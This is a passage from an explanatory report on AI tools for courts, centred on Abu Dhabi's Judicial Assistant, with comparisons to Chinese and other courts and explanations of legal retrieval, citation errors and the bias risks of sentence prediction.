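Software that recommends court outcomes is even older. In 2006, the Zichuan District People's Court in Zibo, in China's Shandong province, introduced sentencing software it had developed with a technology company. The Blavatnik School of Government calls this the first attempt in China to use AI-like technology in sentencing.

This kind of software can be quite simple. In a drink-driving case, the judge selects factors from a list, such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar past cases, which the judge can ignore. The software needs a good database and a sensible definition of "similar", but no language model.

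The High People's Court of Jiangsu province went further with a platform that also compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Such warnings can give a recommendation influence over judges even if it is formally non-binding. ADJD has not announced anything like this for Abu Dhabi.

### Drafting judgments in Suzhou and Shenzhen

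Abu Dhabi was not the first to have a language model draft judgments either. In the second half of 2023, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court tried using generative AI to draft judgments about loans, labour disputes and housing leases, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*. Chinese courts claim 70% accuracy, according to the headline. Accuracy is hard to define for a judgment, since a draft may have every fact right and still reach the wrong result.

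Courts in the island province of Hainan also use AI to draft judgments. The system extracts the main facts of a case and draws on earlier rulings. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that judgments there take over 50% less time to produce, written judgments 70% less, and procedural documents up to 90% less. It is unclear how the first two categories differ.

The largest documented example is in Shenzhen, a city of about 17 million people next to Hong Kong. Its Intermediate People's Court introduced an AI-assisted trial system in June 2024. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* describes four main stages: filing a case, reviewing documents, holding hearings and drafting. The system takes in the case documents and what the parties say during a hearing. It identifies the disputed issues, looks for precedents in the Supreme People's Court's database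 and writes reasons for the judgment. A senior judge said it had spotted inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led her to ask about them at the hearing.

At first the system mainly served non-criminal cases. Newsgd reported that judges had used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. By 2026 it also covered criminal litigation and was about to spread to dozens of other Chinese cities, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*.

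The court said that preparing a document took less than five minutes instead of an hour. It also reported that the city's courts closed 87,000 civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024, 31% more than a year earlier, and that each judge closed an average of 49 a month, up 48.5%.

If total output rose by 31% and output per judge by 48.5%, the number of judges must have fallen by about 12%, from roughly 670 to 590. The courts may have moved judges to other work or counted them differently. Either way, the software cannot have caused the whole increase per judge.

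The figures for 2025 have a similar problem. Zheng reports an average of 744 cases per judge, a 50% increase from 495 in 2024. But Newsgd, writing in the year of the launch, put the usual load at nearly 600, which would make the increase about a quarter. The two numbers may count different things, such as cases received and cases closed. A rise of a quarter would still be a large effect, but cases per judge measures quantity, and a court could do well on it while higher courts overturned more of its judgments.

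Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied how Shenzhen's judges work with the system and called it "arguably the first" systematic use of a language model by a court to generate judicial opinions. That claim depends on the word "systematic", because the Suzhou pilot came earlier. Liu and Li describe a fixed order of work in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons.

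This order is the main difference between Shenzhen's system and the Judicial Assistant, judging by their published descriptions. In Shenzhen, the judge decides the outcome before the model writes a justification for it. Abu Dhabi's tool recommends decisions as well as drafting judgments, and ADJD has not said whether the judge has to decide first.

### China's national policy

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, made such tools national policy in 2022. Its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* told courts to build a working system of AI applications by 2025 and to provide high-level support for the whole judicial process by 2030. Article 8 lists reviewing evidence, automatically suggesting laws and similar cases, helping with adjudication for all types of claim, and generating and reviewing legal documents. These functions cover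 nearly everything Abu Dhabi announced four years later.

The policy also contains ADJD's main safeguard, that a human makes the final decision, so this was not new in 2026. Article 5 forbids AI to decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and allows its results to be used "for supplemental references only". Users may decline to use the tools or stop using them at any time. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in March 2026, when he told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported.

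The policy document is evidence only of intentions, but Chinese courts have since built much of what it set out. The Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal language model, Faxin, in November 2024, according to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026). The court also has a national AI platform with 320 million items of legal information, and Shenzhen's system runs on one of its models.

In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports the court's claim that AI plays a role in every verdict in the country and its estimate that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third. That role could be as small as transcribing the hearing, and the Oxford profile notes that Chinese courts are not equally well equipped. Still, Chen describes a "system of systems" with access to police, prosecution and government databases. If a court's own description is enough to establish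 that a system is integrated, China has a strong claim to have had one first.

HSF Kramer accepts the "world's first" claim in its note to clients, but a few paragraphs later it lists the 206 System and nearly two decades of AI use in Chinese courts.

### Courts outside China

Most other courts with published plans are well behind both China and Abu Dhabi, some of them deliberately. In England and Wales, for example, the British government announced in June 2026 AI legal assistants that would do research and analyse cases for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. According to the UK Government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, developers still had to build the assistants and test them in controlled settings before anyone used them in a real court. A separate tool helps schedule trials, and a minister told the UK Parliament that pilots had begun in Preston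 and Isleworth.

British officials have given different answers on whether AI may influence decisions. On 5 June, O'Reilly (2026) wrote on the courts service's blog that AI might in future assist with "certain aspects of judicial decision-making" (*Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*). Four days later, the Ministry of Justice stressed that the Crown Court tools would play no role in judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October leaves more room for AI than the ministry did, since it provides for AI that will "support but not replace" judicial decisions.

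English judges already use AI for a more modest task. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, explained that judges write a judgment in the normal way and then use AI to suggest an anonymised version, as New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reported. A mistake could reveal somebody's identity, which is serious, but it would not change who wins the case.

On 31 July 2026, three days after ADJD's announcement, India's government told parliament that it was piloting a legal research assistant for judges. IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026) also mentions a tool that turns dictated orders and judgments into text, and a budget of 535.7 million rupees for future technology in the courts. The Czech Republic's iSoud system is closer in function to Abu Dhabi's platform. It would help judges prepare material for their judgments and could start within months,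 according to Brejlová's *V řádu měsíců by v Česku mohl začít fungovat nový AI systém*.

HSF Kramer reports that Singapore's courts use AI for administration and case management but not to make decisions or predict outcomes. The country's Small Claims Tribunals use generative AI to translate documents from Chinese, Malay and Tamil into English. The firm also reports that France's use of AI in criminal justice remains limited and experimental.

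Brazil, Taiwan and Germany all worked on AI tools for drafting or mass claims before 2026. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a generative tool called MARIA in December 2024 to draft case summaries and reports for its justices. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart developed an assistant called OLGA to sort thousands of similar appeals over diesel emissions. Frankfurt's local court tested a program called Frauke, which helps judges assemble judgments on flight delays from standard passages.

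Taiwan's project was the most similar to the Judicial Assistant. In 2023 the Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, announced a system to draft judgments in routine criminal cases of drink-driving and of helping fraudsters by letting them use a bank account. The Judicial Yuan postponed the planned pilot after criticism. Taiwan had named the offences before any judge used the system, so the public could debate whether they were suitable, which is not yet possible in Abu Dhabi.

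Estonia is not a precedent for the Judicial Assistant, because it never had the "robot judge" that such comparisons often attribute to it. The story goes back to a March 2019 article in the magazine Wired, which reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted an AI to decide small claims of up to 7,000 euros. In February 2022 the ministry publicly denied that it was developing an AI judge for small claims or to replace human judges. It was looking at automating procedural steps, such as those in undisputed payment orders.

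The table compares the main systems. The dates in the last column show when the status applied.

| System | Cases | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zichuan District People's Court, China | Criminal | Proposes sentences | Introduced in 2006 |
| 206 System, Shanghai | Criminal | Checks evidence, suggests detention, proposes sentences | First formal adoption in January 2019 |
| Suzhou Intermediate People's Court, China | Loans, labour, leases | Drafts judgments | Pilot in 2023 |
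| Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, China | Civil, commercial and administrative, later also criminal | Analyses files, finds precedents, drafts reasons | In use since June 2024 |
| Judicial Yuan, Taiwan | Drink-driving, assisting fraud | Drafts judgments | Announced in 2023, trial postponed |
| Frauke, Frankfurt | Flight delays | Helps assemble judgments from standard passages | Tested before 2026 |
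| MARIA, Brazil | Supreme Federal Court cases | Drafts summaries and reports | Introduced in December 2024 |
| Small Claims Tribunals, Singapore | Small claims | Translates documents | In use in 2026 |
| Legal Research Analysis Assistant, India | Not specified | Legal research | Pilot in July 2026 |
| Crown Court assistants, England and Wales | Criminal | Research and case analysis | In development in June 2026 |
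| iSoud, Czech Republic | Not specified | Prepares material for judgments | Planned in 2026 |
| Judicial Assistant, Abu Dhabi | Certain criminal cases | Analyses cases, recommends decisions, drafts judgments | In operation since 28 September 2026 |

### What "integrated" would have to mean

If "integrated" only means that one system does several jobs, the Judicial Assistant qualifies, but the 206 System was already checking evidence, guiding police questioning and displaying exhibits in court in 2019. If it means that prosecutors and courts share a system, the 206 System again came first, and it also includes the police.

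More narrowly, Abu Dhabi's Judicial Assistant could be the first tool in official use that both recommends decisions and drafts judgments in criminal cases. In Shenzhen, the model writes the reasons for a decision the judge supplies. The 206 System proposes sentences, but published accounts do not mention it drafting whole judgments.

Even this claim is doubtful. Hainan's courts use AI to draft judgments, and the province also has software that recommends sentences. If both are part of the same system, Hainan had the combination earlier. The combination would also be an odd thing for ADJD to advertise, because it is the part of the design that is hardest to reconcile with the promise that humans decide.

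The finished platform has a better chance of being the world's first. In July ADJD spoke of "the full judicial workflow", which for a criminal case would run from the complaint through charge, trial and appeal to enforcement of the judgment. To be integrated in this sense, the platform would have to carry information from one stage to the next so that, for instance, an appeal judge could see what the system had recommended to the prosecutor. It would also have to include civil, commercial, labour and family cases.

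No system described here clearly does all of that. Shenzhen's system covers several fields of law but belongs to the courts, while the 206 System links the courts to the police and the prosecution but handles only crime. ADJD runs both the courts and the prosecution, so it can connect them without negotiating with another institution. This advantage makes it plausible that its platform is the first of its kind.

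ADJD may not have much time to be first, however. Its schedule ends around March 2028, Shenzhen's system is already spreading to other cities, and China aims to have AI support the whole judicial process by 2030. A Chinese city that connected its court system to a version of the 206 System could be first instead.

The first phase does not meet this standard, because it covers only certain types of criminal case. ADJD could more accurately describe the Judicial Assistant as one of the first tools outside China that officially recommend decisions and draft judgments in criminal cases.

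## Finding the law and citing it correctly

ADJD says the Judicial Assistant cites legislation and earlier rulings in the judgments it drafts, but it has not published how the software finds them. Most systems of this kind turn the case file into text, pick out the facts and charges, retrieve the relevant law, and then check the citations in what the language model writes. ADJD's design may differ, for instance by letting the model run several searches in a row. The closest system with a public description is the Federal Public Prosecution's, introduced in October 2024. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, it can reorganise the facts of a case, transcribe recordings and retrieve relevant legal principles.

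### From the case file to the facts

Part of a criminal file may reach the court as scanned paper, which character recognition software has to convert into text. Arabic makes this difficult because several letters have the same shape and differ only in their dots, so a speck on the scan can turn one word into another. Handwriting and stamps across the text cause more errors. A wrong letter in a name is fairly easy to spot, but a wrong digit in a date or article number is harder to notice because the result still looks normal. Documents that the police or prosecution typed on a computer don't need this step, and they may make up most of the file in a department as digital as ADJD.

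Translation is another source of error. When a witness speaks Urdu or English, the file contains an interpreter's version. The Jais Team, which develops Arabic language models at an Abu Dhabi university, gives an example in *Jais 3* (2026). A maths question translated from English asked how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet five times. The official answer was 130, which is right for 26 letters, but an Arabic reader would count 28 and get 140. Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) built a test, *ALARB*, from Saudi commercial judgments. They had a model translate only the verdicts into English because they had seen legal texts lose quality in translation.

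Once the file is text, a language model can fill in a form with the people, acts, dates, charges and evidence. In an invented case, a phone shop finds three phones missing from its stockroom, and the prosecution charges a shop assistant with theft. The evidence is a camera recording of him entering the stockroom at night, messages in which he offers phones for sale, and a confession that he later withdrew. The form should record that he worked for the owner, that he entered at night and that he withdrew the confession. If the model leaves out the withdrawal, the software will probably never search for the rules on withdrawn confessions, and nothing in the finished draft will show that those rules are missing.

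Omissions are more likely in long files. The Jais Team translated a test of long-document reasoning into Arabic. Each question requires reasoning across about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of company reports, legal texts and similar documents. Among mid-sized models that anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B answered 79% of the questions correctly and Jais-3-32B answered 75%.

### Searching by keyword and by meaning

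The software must now find the articles of law that apply to the shop assistant. Keyword search usually scores articles with a formula called BM25. The formula gives a higher score to articles that contain more of the query's words, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for length so that articles don't score higher just because they are long. This works well when the file and the law use the same words, but it fails when the file uses the term "shop assistant" and the law uses "worker".

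Search by meaning gets around this by comparing the lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

Here *q* is the list of numbers for the query and *d* is the list for the article. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists as vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

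Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, but this example uses three. Suppose the facts of the phone case are represented by (2, 1, 2), an article on theft by employees by (2, 2, 1), and an article on forged cheques by (1, −2, 2). The squares in each list add up to 9, so each has length 3 as a vector, and the scores are divided by 3 × 3 = 9. The theft article scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89 and the cheque article scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44, so the theft article ranks higher.

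Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives an article 1 / (60 + rank) points from each search. An article that comes first by keyword and tenth by meaning gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. One that comes third in both gets 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher. The method favors articles that rank fairly high in both searches, which improves the merged ranking if the searches are about equally reliable and worsens it if one is much less reliable. Some systems then have another model read the top passages alongside the facts and reorder the passages.

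The two standard measures of a search are precision, the share of the results that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant material that the search found. Suppose five articles matter in the phone case: the definition of theft, the heavier penalty for employees, the heavier penalty for theft at night, the rule on phone messages as evidence, and the rule on withdrawn confessions. (These are invented too and do not follow the UAE's penal code.) If the search returns ten articles, including all of these except the one on confessions, its precision is 4/10, or 40%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. If it returned twenty articles, it might also find the one on confessions, which would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 25%.

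For a court, recall matters more than precision, at least up to a point, because a judge can skip an irrelevant article but may not notice a missing one. But extra articles can make a model perform worse, since several of the weaker models in Abu Shairah and colleagues' test predicted verdicts less well when given the relevant regulations than when given only the facts.

High recall also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026), which deals with questions about company documents, recommends testing separately whether the search found the evidence, whether the answer follows from it, and whether the references support the claims. Answers based on judgments should be tested the same way.

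### Evidence rules are the hard part

The phone case was built so that the search would miss the rule on confessions, because something similar happened in a recent experiment. In *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives*, Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy (2026) searched for the articles cited in the judgments of 200 synthetic Saudi divorce cases. The collection contained 252 articles of family law and 129 articles of evidence law. The facts of a case averaged 265 words, and an article averaged about 41.

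Each search scored 1 if the first correct article ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with 0 if it ranked below tenth. The best search by meaning averaged 0.849 over the whole collection, against 0.361 for keyword search, but nearly all of that score came from family law. For the evidence articles alone, the same search scored 0.001. Nine of the sixteen search models put no correct evidence article in the top ten for any of the 161 cases that cited one. Even when searching only the law of evidence, the best model from the overall test scored 0.087.

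The likely reason is that a story about a divorce resembles articles about divorce but not an abstract rule about when an admission counts as proof. A theft file would probably have the same problem, with worse consequences, because the outcome of a criminal case can depend on whether a confession or a phone message is valid evidence. A system could score very well on an overall test while missing the articles needed for an acquittal.

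Shibli and colleagues also fixed much of this by having a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, read the facts and name one to five disputed issues. For each issue, the model wrote a paraphrase in the style of a statute, a list of legal keywords and a guess at the right chapter. The software searched with all three and kept each article's best score. This raised the evidence score to 0.696, and the top ten results contained 75% of the cited evidence articles on average.

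That still leaves out a quarter of them. In one case, WhatsApp messages were the central evidence, but the article on digital evidence ranked only 28th, though the ordinary search had not placed it in the top 50. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the method helped, since it didn't test the splitting into issues separately. The model may have memorized some of the statutes in training, which would help less with obscure local legislation.

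Earlier results were even worse. In 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues tried search by meaning on the facts of Saudi commercial cases, called the results "extremely poor", and wrote multiple-choice questions instead. Their search model, from OpenAI, scored only 0.111 in Shibli and colleagues' test, so the choice of model probably explains part of the failure. A court that built its search in 2024 and never replaced the model could be getting much worse results than are now possible.

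### What is difficult about Arabic

Arabic attaches words such as "and", "by" and "the" to the word that follows, so "and by the theft" is a single written word. A search for the exact word "theft" misses it unless the software first strips off the attachments. Shibli and colleagues stripped them off, and also tried matching runs of four letters instead of whole words. When the query was the raw facts of a case, matching four-letter runs did much worse than matching whole words. But after the language model had split the cases into issues, matching four-letter runs was the best method for both laws. No single setting is always best for Arabic, so ADJD would need to test each change on its own files.

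Written Arabic also usually leaves out short vowels, so one spelling can have several readings. The three letters *q-t-l* can mean "he killed" (*qatala*) or "he was killed" (*qutila*). Readers and language models both have to work out which is meant from the rest of the sentence.

The best models are now good at identifying the correct vowels and grammatical role of a word. *Jais 3* includes a test of this, with four-option multiple-choice questions about a marked word. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 97% right, GPT-5.6 Sol 95% and Claude Sonnet 5 92%. Gemma-4-31B, which a court could run on its own computers, also got 97%, while Jais-2-70B, an older Arabic model, got only 64%. About half of the questions are about words with several possible readings, so the error rate in ordinary text should be lower.

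### How well models know the law of the Gulf

Models that read Arabic well may still get the law wrong. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested whether three freely available models could identify which article of a law governed a given matter. Half of the questions concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and half Saudi Arabia's data protection law, and each was written in both Arabic and English. On direct questions about the GDPR, the models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time. On the Saudi law, they did so only 7% to 40% of the time, and most of their answers were wrong article numbers rather than replies such as "I don't know". The language of the question made little difference. The models had presumably been trained on far more text about the GDPR.

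Tests of Arabic legal knowledge are recent. *ArabLegalEval* (Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, an early Jais model and others on questions drawn from Saudi legal documents. Most tests still cover Saudi law, but *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026) added one on UAE law in May 2026. Its questions, written by Arabic legal experts, cover civil, commercial and penal law, and each was put to the models with and without the relevant statute in the prompt. The Jais Team later ran newer models on the same questions.

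| Test | Law | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Shairah and colleagues, 2025 | Saudi commercial law | Pick the article the court cited from four | GPT-4o 90% with random wrong options from the same law; GPT-4.1 77% with similar ones |
| Mai and colleagues, May 2026 | UAE law | Answer short questions | Best model 0.99 with the statute, 0.495 without |
| Alrajeh, July 2026 | Saudi data protection law | Name the governing article from memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash 40%, Nemotron-3-Super 13%, GPT-OSS-120B 7% |
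| *Jais 3*, November 2026 | UAE civil, commercial and penal law | Answer short questions, with and without the statute | GPT-5.6 Sol 81%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 78%, Claude Sonnet 5 77%, Jais-3-375B 71% |

The result from May is the best argument for retrieval. When given the statute, the best model answered almost every question correctly, while the best model without it got only half right. The test supplied the right statute, however, and a retrieval system would have to find it. The top score without the statute went to a model from Arabic.AI, which helped develop the test, but if the test was biased in that model's favour, the true gap is even larger.

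Newer models seem to remember more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81% in total. If it also gets about 99% with the statute, and the two halves count equally, it gets about 62% without the statute, which is too low to rely on for a judgment. Part of the rise may come from different test conditions, because Mai and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and the Jais Team left it on. The Jais Team also removed 11 of the 200 questions after three AI models had all judged them faulty, often because the official answer was wrong.

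Abu Shairah and colleagues' result shows that choosing the right article is difficult even after a good search, because a search by meaning returns similar articles, which models have the most trouble telling apart. The models they tested are now old, and current ones would presumably do better, but similar articles remain the hard case for human readers too.

### Which law and which judgments to search

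An article can be genuine and relevant but no longer in force. Saudi Arabia repealed Article 32 of its data protection law, and when Alrajeh asked models about it, two of four answers described contents it no longer has. Some deadlines appear only in the regulations issued under the law, but six of nine answers attributed them to an article of the law itself. These samples are tiny, but similar errors could occur with UAE law, which also has statutes and regulations, as well as separate federal and local legislation.

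Criminal courts generally judge an act by the law in force when it happened, so a court that tries an old theft in 2026 may need an article that has since changed. The collection therefore needs to keep repealed articles and record a start date and an end date for every version of every article, and the search needs the date of the offence. A model that copies citations from old judgments will copy outdated article numbers, because the federal Criminal Procedures Law dates from 2022 and earlier judgments cite the law it replaced.

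The software can filter sources by place and version before it searches. *UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures* (2026) tested such filters on questions about UAE public services in Arabic and English. As the title indicates, filtering helped, but the tested software still had trouble routing questions to the right sources. Filtering for the wrong emirate is worse than not filtering at all, because it removes the correct answer before the search starts.

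The role of precedent also affects what the software should look for. In a common-law system such as England's, a judgment's authority comes from how the court reasoned about particular facts, so a lawyer looks for earlier cases with similar facts. In Abu Dhabi the written code comes first, and earlier rulings matter mostly because they show how the Court of Cassation has interpreted it. A search for the phone case should therefore start with the articles on theft and evidence, then find the principles the court has attached to each. A ruling about some other stolen item could be more useful than one about a stolen phone if it settles what "at night" means.

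Software that returns the most similar past cases would mostly find trial judgments, because there are many more of them, and these are not binding in later cases. They are still useful for comparing criminal sentences, as in Shanghai's 206 System, but a draft should not present them as authority.

The software must also identify which court a principle comes from. Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Ras Al Khaimah and the federal judiciary each have their own courts, which may read the same article of the penal code differently. A principle from Dubai may persuade an Abu Dhabi judge, but it lacks the protection that Abu Dhabi law gives to the principles of its own Court of Cassation. That court can also abandon a principle, so the software needs a record of whether each one still stands. Otherwise, a search could return a principle that twenty judgments repeat and miss the later decision that overturned it.

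### *ArabyAds v Gulrez*

Abu Dhabi already has a court decision on unchecked citations, though it comes from the ADGM courts. Arabyads Holding had a dispute with a former employee, Gulrez Alam. Alam's lawyers, MIO Legal Consultants, filed a defence of 327 paragraphs with 233 pages of exhibits, according to Morgan Lewis' *ADGM Courts Judgment Serves as a Warning Regarding Proper Use of AI* (2026). The company's lawyers looked up the authorities and found that some did not exist, some had wrong citations, and others did not support the points they were cited for.

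On 18 December 2025, Justice Paul Heath ordered the firm to pay 282,508 dirhams (about 77,000 US dollars) in wasted costs, as Bar and Bench's *Abu Dhabi court slaps ₹63 lakh costs on law firm* reports. Wasted costs are legal expenses caused by the misconduct of the other side's lawyers, who pay them instead of their client. Alam separately had to pay 245,000 dirhams in costs. The judge called the failure to verify the research "reckless" and a breach of the rules of conduct, according to The Legal 500's profile of the winning firm, *Matouk Bassiouny & Hennawy*.

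Outer Temple Chambers, whose barrister represented the company, says in *ADGM Court awards wasted costs against law firm for misuse of AI* that the case is probably the first of its kind in the UAE. Clyde & Co's *The use of AI in employment litigation* (2026) calls it a landmark. The case does not bind ADJD's courts, but the way the errors came to light is relevant to them. The other side had a strong reason to look up every authority and did so before the court relied on any of them. The parties see a judgment only after the judge has signed it, so no opponent checks the citations in a draft, and a defendant without a lawyer may never look them up.

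### How often citations are wrong

Retrieval reduces errors but has not eliminated them. The best-known evidence is a Stanford University study by Magesh and colleagues, which tested commercial research tools for American lawyers in 2024. The tools searched legal databases before answering, and some vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An earlier study had found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. These products have changed a great deal since, so the figures should not be used to estimate the error rate of a tool launched in September 2026.

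In more recent measurements, the rate of false citations fell and then rose again. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. The share that did not exist or belonged to a different case fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, possibly in part because newer models cite more cases and less famous ones. At that rate, a draft with 15 case citations would contain about one false citation on average. GPT-5.1 is already a year old, and a model that gets its authorities from a good search should do much better.

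A real judgment cited for something it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one, because the reader has to open the judgment and understand it, not just check that it exists. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters worldwide involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the matters concern orders by judges. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. The true share is probably higher, because the tracker counts only errors that came to light and this type is harder to catch.

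Demir's own experiment suggests why it happens. He took 5,314 passages from American judgments, each with a gap where the court had described what an earlier case decided, and asked models to pick the right description from five. In 1,670 passages he replaced the right answer with a similar but wrong one and added the option "none of these". General-purpose models still picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash made this mistake least often and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, made it most often. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a system that reasons for longer might do better.

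A court search will often fail to return the right authority, as the results for evidence articles showed. The model must still cite something, and it has ten passages that look relevant. If it cites the closest one, the citation will be wrong but pass every simple check, because the article exists, is in force and covers roughly the right subject.

### Checking a citation

The software can check whether a citation exists without any AI, by looking up the article or judgment number in the official collection and rejecting the citation if there is no match. Alrajeh recommends doing this before the user sees the answer, and warns against relying on the model's own confidence, because 91% of the false citations came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. For statutes, the check also has to compare the contents, because a wrong article number usually exists and looks plausible. When a question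 had a correct article, 40% of the wrong answers were within three articles of it.

ADJD is better placed to check citations than an American law firm. Liu and colleagues found that AI checkers struggled partly because the free database they used was incomplete. Of 132 genuine citations missing from it, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. ADJD holds its own courts' judgments, and the official gazettes contain the laws. If ADJD has digitised all its judgments, any cited Abu Dhabi judgment that is missing from its database is invented.

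Checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the source, and AI does this only moderately well. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from American legal briefs and had AI agents look for them with search tools. GPT-5 found 84% of all the errors and 83% of the false descriptions of what a case decided. But only 41% of its warnings were correct, so a judge checking them would have found more false alarms than real errors. Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model was right in 76% of its warnings but found only 63% of the errors. A checker like this could help a judge decide what to read first, but the judge would still have to read the sources.

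A simpler measure is to make citations quick to check. For each legal statement in a draft, the Judicial Assistant could show the exact passage it relies on, with the date of the law and a link to the full judgment. If it found no supporting passage, it could leave the citation blank. Demir found that accepting Gemini's answer only when a second, specialised model agreed cut the number of wrong citations in half. However, the system also rejects some correct citations. The most cautious model in the experiment rejected 26% of the passages that did have a right answer. This is worth accepting in a criminal court, because an unnecessary blank takes the judge a few minutes to fill, while a wrong citation can help convict somebody.

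## Recommending a decision and drafting the judgment

Once the Judicial Assistant has the facts and the relevant law, it has to propose an outcome. ADJD has not said how the software does this. It could apply fixed rules, predict from past cases, or have a language model reason over the file. It could also combine these methods, for instance using rules to find the range of penalties and past cases to choose a penalty within that range. Accuracy means something different for each method, so a figure such as 90% is of little use until the developer explains what it measures.

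### Fixed rules

A rule-based system treats a law as a list of conditions. For the shop assistant accused of stealing three phones, the rule on theft by employees might look like this:

$$\text{took property} \land \text{no consent} \land \text{meant to keep it} \land \text{worked for owner} \Rightarrow \text{heavier penalty range}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The user enters yes or no for each condition, and the program returns an offence and a range of penalties. The program is accurate if its rules match the law and it applies them correctly to the answers, but someone still has to decide whether the assistant meant to keep the phones.

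Language models can now do much of the preparation. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system for Chinese criminal law in which a model helps translate statutes into conditions. One copy of the model then searches the case for facts that support liability, while another looks for missing elements and exceptions, as a defence lawyer would. Finally, a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold together, rejects every article whose conditions the facts don't meet.

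The solver made the biggest difference. On a 100-point score that combines precision and recall in choosing the articles specific to an offence, GPT-5.2 alone got 70. Having two copies of the model argue lowered the score to 61, but the full system, in which the solver checks their proposals, got 79.

Fixed rules do much less to determine the sentence, partly because the law usually sets a range and the judge chooses a point within it. Even when the researchers supplied the correct articles, LexGuard's predictions differed from the real sentence by about 10 months, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system covers only statutes and cannot fully represent provisions that legislators left vague on purpose. In Abu Dhabi, it would also need the principles of the Court of Cassation.

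### Predicting from past cases

A statistical predictor, like the part of Shanghai's 206 System that proposes sentences, uses past cases to predict a sentence or a probability of conviction from details such as the offence and the value of the stolen goods. An "accurate" prediction is normally one that is close to what past judges decided, whether or not they were right.

Some predictive models have a better benchmark. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model that predicted whether defendants in New York would fail to return to court if released on bail. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports their finding that using the model in place of judges could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The model predicted an event, and for released defendants the court could see whether it happened. No similar event after a theft conviction shows what the right sentence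 was. *Man and Machine* (2026) notes that the use of such risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole decisions has raised concerns about transparency and reliability.

An invented example shows how a predictor can carry an existing disparity forward. Two courts have sentenced 400 people for theft by an employee, all on similar facts. Court A gave each of its 300 defendants 6 months, and Court B gave each of its 100 defendants 10 months. Sixty of Court A's defendants and 80 of Court B's lived in housing provided by their employer, but this did not affect their sentences in either court.

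The table gives the sentence in months that three simple predictors would recommend, each using the average of the matching past cases.

| Data used | Court A, company housing | Court A, other housing | Court B, company housing | Court B, other housing | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence only | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Offence and court | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Offence and housing | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 1.1 |

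The predictor that knows the court reproduces the disparity exactly, and its developer could truthfully advertise that it makes no errors. A predictor given only the offence recommends (300 × 6 + 100 × 10) / 400 = 7 months for everybody. This treats like cases alike, but 7 months is close to Court A's practice only because Court A had more cases. If 10 months was the right sentence, this predictor is wrong in both courts instead of only in Court A.

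In the last row, the developers remove the court to make the predictor fair but keep the housing. People in company housing get (60 × 6 + 80 × 10) / 140 = 8.3 months, because most of them were sentenced in the harsher court. Everyone else gets (240 × 6 + 20 × 10) / 260 = 6.3 months. Two defendants with the same offence in the same courtroom could then receive recommendations two months apart based only on their housing, which neither court had ever done. This predictor still scores better than the one that uses only the offence.

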